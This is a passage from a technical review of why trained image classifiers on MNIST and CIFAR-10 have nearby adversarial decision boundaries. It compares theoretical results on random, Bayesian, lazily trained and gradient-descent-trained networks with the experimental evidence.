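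The useful directions are unknown for real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On MNIST, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance was nearly the same at all frequencies.

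To test whether the data caused the pattern on MNIST, researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the networks again. Accuracy hardly changed, at 99.34% instead of 99.35% for one network, but the boundary was now close at high frequencies and far at low ones. The architecture was the same, so it can't have caused the original pattern.

The uniform pattern on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because a random network would also produce it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images and trained a new network. Its boundary was far away in the high-frequency directions. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 89.7%, compared with 93.0% for the original network. Training the original network for a few more epochs on the filtered images also moved its boundary away in those directions. The original network's boundary had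 therefore been close at high frequencies because of detail in the photographs, not randomness left over from initialization.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on enlarged images, where networks became more vulnerable even though the extra pixels added no information. One possible reason is that copying pixels creates sharp edges between blocks, so enlarged images still contain high frequencies that a network can use. Weight decay may matter too. With the CIFAR-10 settings that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report, it would shrink a weight that receives no other updates by a factor of roughly 30,000 over training, which would erase its random starting value. One could test both explanations by attacking networks trained on enlarged images, once with changes that are constant within each block and once with changes that average to zero within each block.

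Trained networks can be sensitive to changes in many directions. For each CIFAR-10 image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that flips the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly with each new direction, and in most cases the boundary was also close in directions between these. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine such directions, because the differences between its outputs depend on nine independent combinations of the pixels. A random network that is nearly linear around an image should therefore have about nine directions in which the boundary is close, far fewer than the trained networks had.

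Different images may also share their sensitive directions. For networks with 784 inputs, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identified a seven-dimensional subspace that contains much of the adversarial perturbations. Removing the part of the perturbations in that subspace reduced their effect by about two thirds, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace barely reduced it. Wide random ReLU networks with one hidden layer also have a direction that works for every input, though it is unrelated to the classes, so shared directions alone are not a sign of training.

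Adversarial training changes which directions a network is sensitive to, and the largest changes are not always in the directions of the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that these perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the distance to the boundary increased most at high frequencies. The network stopped using fine detail it had relied on before, and its test accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.9%.

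Training on a few altered images can move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions and continued training. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the directions of the original perturbations. It changed far less near 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

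## What theory says about networks after training

Proofs about the distance to the decision boundary in random networks don't apply directly once training has changed the weights. Theorists have extended them by assuming that a random network produced the labels, or that training barely changes the weights. Other results cover directions in which the training data don't vary, or networks in the limit of infinite training time.

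### Labels from a random network

De Palma and colleagues extended their 2021 guarantee to Bayesian training, which treats the random network as a prior distribution over functions and updates it on the training labels. Their argument has three premises:

1. A random network f produces the labels, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The training inputs xᵢ can be anything.
2. The trained classifier g is a random draw from the posterior, which is the distribution of random networks of the same kind that reproduce those labels.
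3. The probability is an average over all the label sets y that f could have produced.

Let A be any property of a classifier, such as having a boundary within distance r of a given input. Then

P(g has A) = Σ P(y) · P(A given y) = P(A),

where the sum runs over all label sets and the last term is the probability for an untrained network. Once the labels are known, f and g are independent draws from the same posterior, so g has the same distribution as f. The lower bound on the distance therefore holds for g too.

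This averaging is also why the result doesn't apply to one fixed set of real labels. Suppose the probability that the boundary lies too close to an input averages 1% over all label sets. The probability could still be above 50% for label sets that together account for up to 2% of the total. A binary task on MNIST has 2^60,000 possible label sets, and the real one makes up a negligible part of the average.

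De Palma and colleagues used the task of returning the last bit of a string as a counterexample. Given enough training strings for this task, almost all classifiers in the posterior of a random linear classifier have a label that flipping a single bit can change. This barely affects the average over label sets, because a random linear classifier almost never produces the labels for this task.

De Palma and colleagues conjecture that an extension to trained networks will require labels that look "typical" of the random network at initialization. They don't define "typical", but real labels differ from a random network's labels in at least one way, which is how often two images get different labels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the cosine of the angle between two CIFAR-10 photographs is about 0.78 on average. A random fully connected network with two hidden layers and no biases gives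 such a pair different labels about 18% of the time. In the two-class task that De Palma and colleagues used, half of all pairs have different labels. This difference alone doesn't imply a different boundary distance.

### Bayesian networks under attack

De Palma and colleagues expect random networks to resemble Bayesian networks more than networks trained by gradient descent, which could help explain the shorter distances on CIFAR-10. They cite evidence that Bayesian networks are more robust, including *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020). That paper studies a different kind of classifier, which averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior.

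Its theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. In that limit, every trained network has zero loss on the whole surface where the data lie, so the gradient of the loss can only be perpendicular to that surface. For every such network, there is another that gives the same outputs on the data but has the opposite gradient at a given point. If the prior gives both the same weight, their gradients cancel in the average, so an attack that relies on the average gradient has no direction to follow.

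Carbone and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two approximations to the posterior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and the cheaper variational inference (VI). They attacked 500 images, allowing each pixel to change by 0.1, and averaged the gradient over 250 networks. One attack was PGD, and the other was FGSM, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. For comparison, they also changed every pixel by 0.1 up or down at random. These are the shares of images that kept the correct label:

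| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes caused more errors than either attack. Carbone and colleagues take this to confirm that the gradient carries no useful information. But it also means that the attacks missed nearby boundaries. In the first row, random signs gave a wrong label for at least 12% of the images on which PGD had failed. The failure of the two attacks therefore doesn't show that the boundary is far away.

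Even if the attacks had been reliable, the result would not support the comparison with random networks. In a random linear classifier with ten classes, the average ℓ∞ distance from a digit to the boundary is at most about 0.01. If nearly all digits were more than 0.1 from the boundary, Bayesian training would have increased the distance at least tenfold, whereas the argument of De Palma and colleagues implies no change. That argument also concerns a single draw from the posterior, and Carbone and colleagues found that the gradients of single draws were far from zero.

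A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), emphasizes that the guarantee applies to the average over the sampled networks, even when those networks are vulnerable. It also reports that Bayesian networks resisted gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks did. This is better evidence, because vanishing gradients can't cause such attacks to fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found that a Bayesian network withstood perturbations computed for an ordinary network. Because those perturbations were aimed at the ordinary network's boundary, the result is only weak evidence about the distance to the Bayesian network's own boundary.

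Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined these claims in *Attacking Bayes* (2024) and found that even networks trained with HMC were highly susceptible to fairly simple attacks. They also identified errors in earlier evaluations. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Bayesian training keeps the boundary farther away than gradient descent does.

### Training that barely moves the weights

De Palma and colleagues have another reason to expect their guarantee to extend to trained networks. In very wide networks, gradient descent can fit the training data while hardly changing any individual weight, which is called lazy training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation in the weights, and its training resembles Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process.

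Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that such networks still have adversarial examples at a relative distance of order 1/√n. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

φ(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(0, wₛ·x), with ‖x‖ = 1.

Each aₛ is 1 or −1 and stays fixed. Each weight vector wₛ starts with independent standard Gaussian entries and may move by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. For n = 784, m = 1,000 and C₀ = 10, the limit is 0.32, or about 1.1% of the vector's initial length of 28.

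The proof checks that the facts behind the gradient-step argument for random networks survive such small movements:

- The output changes by at most C₀. Each neuron's value changes by at most C₀/√m, and the sum has m terms, each multiplied by 1/√m.
- The gradient norm starts near √(n/2), or about 20 for n = 784. The movement of the weights changes the gradient directly by at most C₀. It can also switch neurons on or off, but only those whose input started within C₀/√m of zero. With C₀ = 10 and 100,000 neurons, these are about 2.5% of the total.
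- The gradient still changes little over a short step away from x, because few neurons switch there.

When the output has constant size and the gradient is of order √n, the boundary lies within a distance of order 1/√n. This result holds simultaneously for every network in the permitted region, whatever algorithm trained it, including adversarial training. Wang and colleagues deduce that at least 90% of inputs have an adversarial example within this distance, up to logarithmic factors.

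The theorem constrains how the distance scales with n, but still allows training to change the distance considerably. With C₀ = 10 and n = 784, the output could grow to about 10 while the gradient norm stays near 20. The distance to the boundary would then be half the input's length, compared with a median of 2.4% of that length before training. Lazy training is therefore compatible with the increases measured on MNIST.

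The conditions on the width are also far from practice. The number of neurons must be at least of order n^2.4 and at most of order exp(n^0.24). If the unspecified constants equal 1, then at n = 784 the minimum is 8.8 million neurons and the maximum is 141. With those constants, both conditions can hold only when the input has at least about three million values.

Wang and colleagues also tested the scaling on trained networks. They used the MNIST digits 0 and 1, resized to between 5 × 5 and 28 × 28 pixels, and networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons. They stopped training if any neuron's weights left the permitted region, but every network had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they measured the shortest step along the gradient that changed the network's predicted label.

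The length of this step relative to the image fell roughly as 1/√n. The experiment kept the task fixed while n changed by a factor of 31, but it measured the distance in only one direction, and telling 0 from 1 is an unusually easy task. When Wang and colleagues let the weights move farther, the required step became longer.

They then used adversarial training but pushed the weights back into the permitted region after each update. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply at a relative distance of about 5/√n. This is about seven times the median for a random network, but both distances are proportional to 1/√n.

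At n = 784, they also attacked networks with a change of 20% of the image's length and varied the limit on how far the weights could move. Networks became completely robust to the attack once the limit rose slightly above 25/√m. With m = 1,000 neurons, that is 0.79, or 2.8% of a weight vector's initial length. At this size, weight changes that still look small can therefore be enough to remove the vulnerability.

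The activation function can also matter. In 2023, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli proved that random features models, in which only the output layer is trained, are not robust, however many parameters they have. They also found that linearized networks with even activation functions can be robust if they have enough parameters. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because ReLU is not even, but it means linearization alone doesn't make a trained network fragile.

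### What remains of the initial function

In the lazy regime, the trained network is the sum of the random function it started with and a learned correction. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) study how much each part contributes to the network's sensitivity. Their networks learn the function xᵀBx plus a constant from unlimited Gaussian data. They measure sensitivity by the average squared norm of the network's gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target function. This task has no decision boundary, so the results describe gradients rather than distances to a boundary.

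When they train the hidden layer fully, using quadratic activations, the initial weights leave no trace in the limit. The network learns the best approximation to B that its width allows, and

normalized test error + normalized sensitivity → 1.

For example, if B weights all directions equally and the network has half as many neurons as inputs, both terms equal one half. With enough neurons, the error vanishes and the network is exactly as sensitive as the target, so its sensitivity depends only on the task.

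Dohmatob and Bietti report that, in lazy training, the initial function adds its own sensitivity to the total without affecting the test error. These two statements are hard to reconcile. In their quadratic model, the learned correction can take any form that the initial function can, so training with unlimited data could cancel the initial function. If training leaves it in place, both the sensitivity and the test error should rise.

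With real data, nothing makes training cancel the initial function away from the training images. The scale of the initial weights could then affect robustness, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found such an effect in *Robustness in deep learning*. They measure how much the output changes, to first order, when the input moves a short distance in a random direction. As with random bit flips, such changes are a poor guide to the boundary distance. Their measure also doesn't account for the size of the output, which determines how far it has to fall before the label changes.

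For lazy training, Zhu and colleagues proved that their upper bound on this sensitivity first rises and then falls as the layers get wider. The bound grows with depth under He initialization, which keeps signals at a constant size from layer to layer, but shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional layer under LeCun initialization, which gives the weights half the variance.

Before training, this benefit of depth doesn't affect the boundary distance, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't move its boundary. After training, the scale can matter because the labels determine how large the outputs should be, so a smaller initial function makes up a smaller part of the final one.

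Their experiments on MNIST used fully connected networks with 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer. As width increased, sensitivity rose and then fell, and it changed with depth as predicted for each initialization. They also trained networks with one hidden layer from much smaller initial weights, which had to change a lot relative to their starting size. These networks were considerably less sensitive than lazily trained ones, at least to changes in random directions.

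### Directions that training never touches

Some of the initial randomness can survive even when the weights move a long way, as it did for the copied pixels in enlarged images. More generally, suppose all the training images lie in a subspace P of the input space. In a fully connected network, plain gradient descent only adds multiples of the training images xᵢ to a first-layer neuron's weights w, so after any number of steps,

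w(trained) = w(initial) + Σ cᵢxᵢ,

and every xᵢ lies in P. The part of w perpendicular to P therefore keeps its initial random value.

For fixed labels, part of the Bayesian argument holds in the directions perpendicular to P. Labels for images in P contain no information about the perpendicular part of the first-layer weights, so the posterior for that part equals the prior. Networks drawn independently from the posterior therefore have perpendicular slopes that are independent random vectors with mean zero. Averaging 100 of these networks makes this part of the gradient about ten times smaller, the kind of cancellation Carbone and colleagues observed.

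Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let q be the number of unused dimensions, m the number of hidden neurons and k the number of those neurons that are on at x. With standard initialization, the perpendicular part of the trained network's gradient at x has length at least √(kq/(2mn)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−q/16). If half of the neurons are on and half of the dimensions are unused, this bound is 0.35, the same order as in a random network.

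A large slope doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so they also construct a perturbation. It is a signed sum of the neurons' perpendicular weights, and the same direction works for every input in P that has the same label. Its length is at most

8√2 · |φ(x)| · (m/k′) · √(n/q),

where k′ is the number of neurons that are on and push the output towards the other label. Such perturbations are a particularly undesirable kind of error, because they move an image away from all the training data and no closer to the other class.

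The proof requires q to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²n). With 784 inputs, the proof covers only networks with at most three hidden neurons, even if nearly every dimension is unused. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement as a technical limitation of the proof.

The factor |φ(x)| matters more in practice. Training leaves the perpendicular slope roughly unchanged but usually increases the output, so the boundary moves farther away in the unused directions. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the smallest output on the training set is of order ln²n, which is much less than √n when n is large. But at n = 784, the size of an MNIST image, ln²n is 44 and √n is 28, so their asymptotic argument gives no useful limit on the distance.

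They also show that starting from smaller weights or using weight decay can remove the leftover sensitivity. Weight decay multiplies the unused part of the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The theorem requires this part to shrink by a factor of √(2n), which is about 40 at n = 784. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that takes about 74,000 steps, or 157 passes through MNIST in batches of 128 images.

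Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller initial weights on a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They attacked 200 images with perturbations confined to the subspace, perturbations perpendicular to it and unrestricted perturbations. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace. With ordinary initial weights, the shortest route to the boundary must therefore have led partly out of the subspace.

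### Unused directions in MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST experiment created its unused directions by projecting the images. Melamed and colleagues motivate the assumption by noting that a small number of directions contain most of the variation in real images. In MNIST, 153 directions contain 95% of the variation, and in CIFAR-10, 216 do. But the other directions still contain some variation, and the derivation applies only to directions in which the images do not vary at all.

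MNIST has some directions of this kind. Roughly 70 of its 784 pixels, all near the edge, are blank in every training digit. In a linear classifier, training doesn't change the weights on these pixels, which make up about 30% of the initial gradient's length.

An attack that changes only these border pixels is still weak. Only about half of them can help, and raising all of those from 0 to 1 can cancel an output about 4.4 times the median size before training. If training increases the outputs by more than this factor, the border pixels alone can't change the label of a typical digit. They could still contribute a little to an attack on the whole image.

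What training leaves unchanged also depends on the preprocessing and the optimizer. If the blank pixels have a constant value other than zero, as in the 2018 experiment with bits of ±1, training shifts all their weights by the same amount, so only the differences between those weights stay the same. Adam rescales each weight's update separately. It leaves the weights of pixels that are always zero unchanged, but it can change the weights along other pixel combinations that never vary.

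CIFAR-10 probably has no exactly unused directions, because its 50,000 photographs almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions, but it has many directions with very little variation. Outside the 216 main directions, the average variation per direction is about 250 times smaller than inside them. In a linear model trained on squared error, the initial weights fade at a rate proportional to the variation, so they would take about 250 times as long to fade in these directions. For MNIST, the corresponding factor is about 78.

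In a convolutional network, a 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image has only nine weights, and the patches it is applied to in a set of digits vary in all nine directions. Gradient descent therefore changes every part of the filter, even though the border of the image is always blank. The networks that De Palma and colleagues trained in 2021 were convolutional, so weights that training leaves unchanged don't explain their results.

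It would also predict that the distance increases for CIFAR-10, where the boundary in fact moved closer to the photographs. The distance shrinks only if training makes the slope grow faster than the output in directions where the images do vary.

### When training creates the vulnerability

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can favour a nearby boundary whatever the initial weights were. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and N training points of length √n that are almost perpendicular to one another. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, further training on the usual loss increases the outputs without limit. Earlier work had shown that the direction of the weights then approaches a stationary point of the problem

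minimize the squared size of all the weights and biases, subject to yᵢφ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training points.

A simple example shows the conflict. Take n perpendicular training points, half of them labelled 1 and half −1, and give each point its own neuron. The neuron adds to the output if its point has label 1 and subtracts from it otherwise. Here are two networks that classify every point correctly, with figures for n = 784:

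| | Large biases | No biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/n | xⱼ/n |
| Bias of neuron j | −1 | 0 |
| Squared size of weights and bias, per neuron | 1.005 | 0.0013 |
| Output on training points | ±1 | ±1 |
| Distance to the boundary | At least 14 (50% of the input's length) | At most 1.4 (5%) |

In the network with large biases, a small change to a training point affects only that point's neuron, because the biases keep all the others far below their switching points. Without biases, the other neurons are exactly at their switching points. A small step towards all the points of the other class then turns on half of the neurons slightly, and together they cancel the output. Training tends to produce the network without biases because its parameters are much smaller.

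The general theorem covers networks of any width. If each class makes up at least a fixed fraction of the data, every training point's label can be flipped by moving the point along the same direction, Σ yᵢxᵢ, with the sign depending on the label. The required perturbation has length of order √(n/N), or 1/√N relative to the input's length. However, Vardi and colleagues also prove that a network with at least N neurons can keep every training point at a distance from the decision boundary that is a constant fraction of the point's length.

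The relative distance can therefore scale as 1/√n for a reason unrelated to random weights. When the number of training points N is proportional to n, the theorem's upper bound has the same form as the random-network law. If N stays fixed while n grows, the bound stays constant, whereas the distance in a random network keeps falling. At a fixed n, adding training points lowers the bound. Experiments that vary only the image size can't test how the bound depends on N.

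The theorem requires N to be at most about n/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two training points. Real images don't come close to meeting this condition. When CIFAR-10 photographs are scaled to length √n, their average inner product is about 0.78n, which makes the limit on N less than 1. Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger datasets by applying the condition only to the points with the smallest outputs, but these points must still be almost perpendicular to each other.

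The theorem's conclusion may hold under broader conditions than the theorem assumes. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, for n from 100 to 1,000 and N up to n^1.5, or about 32,000 points. At least 92% of the points ended up with nearly the smallest output. A change much shorter than √n, along a single direction, flipped the network's classification of all these points. The distances were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

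These experiments used no real images, and both the theorem and the measurements concern training points. The robust network in the proof gives each training point its own neuron and outputs zero far from all of them, so it memorizes the data without learning a rule for new images. The result shows that gradient descent fails to find a more robust way to fit the training set, but not that a more robust and equally accurate classifier exists for photographs.

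The theorem also describes a very late stage of training. Vardi and colleagues continued their experiments until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. With their exponential loss, that requires outputs of at least 69. By then the learned weights are much larger than whatever remains of the random initial weights. Ordinary training stops far earlier, often when outputs are still below 10, so leftover randomness and the preference for small weights could both affect the boundary.

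One could separate these two causes by training two fully connected networks on the same images from different random weights, then testing each network's adversarial perturbations on the other. The perturbations Melamed and colleagues construct consist of one network's initial weights, so they should rarely work on the other network. The direction Σ yᵢxᵢ depends only on the training data, so it should work on both. Vardi and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations often transfer between trained networks, which suggests many of them come from the data.
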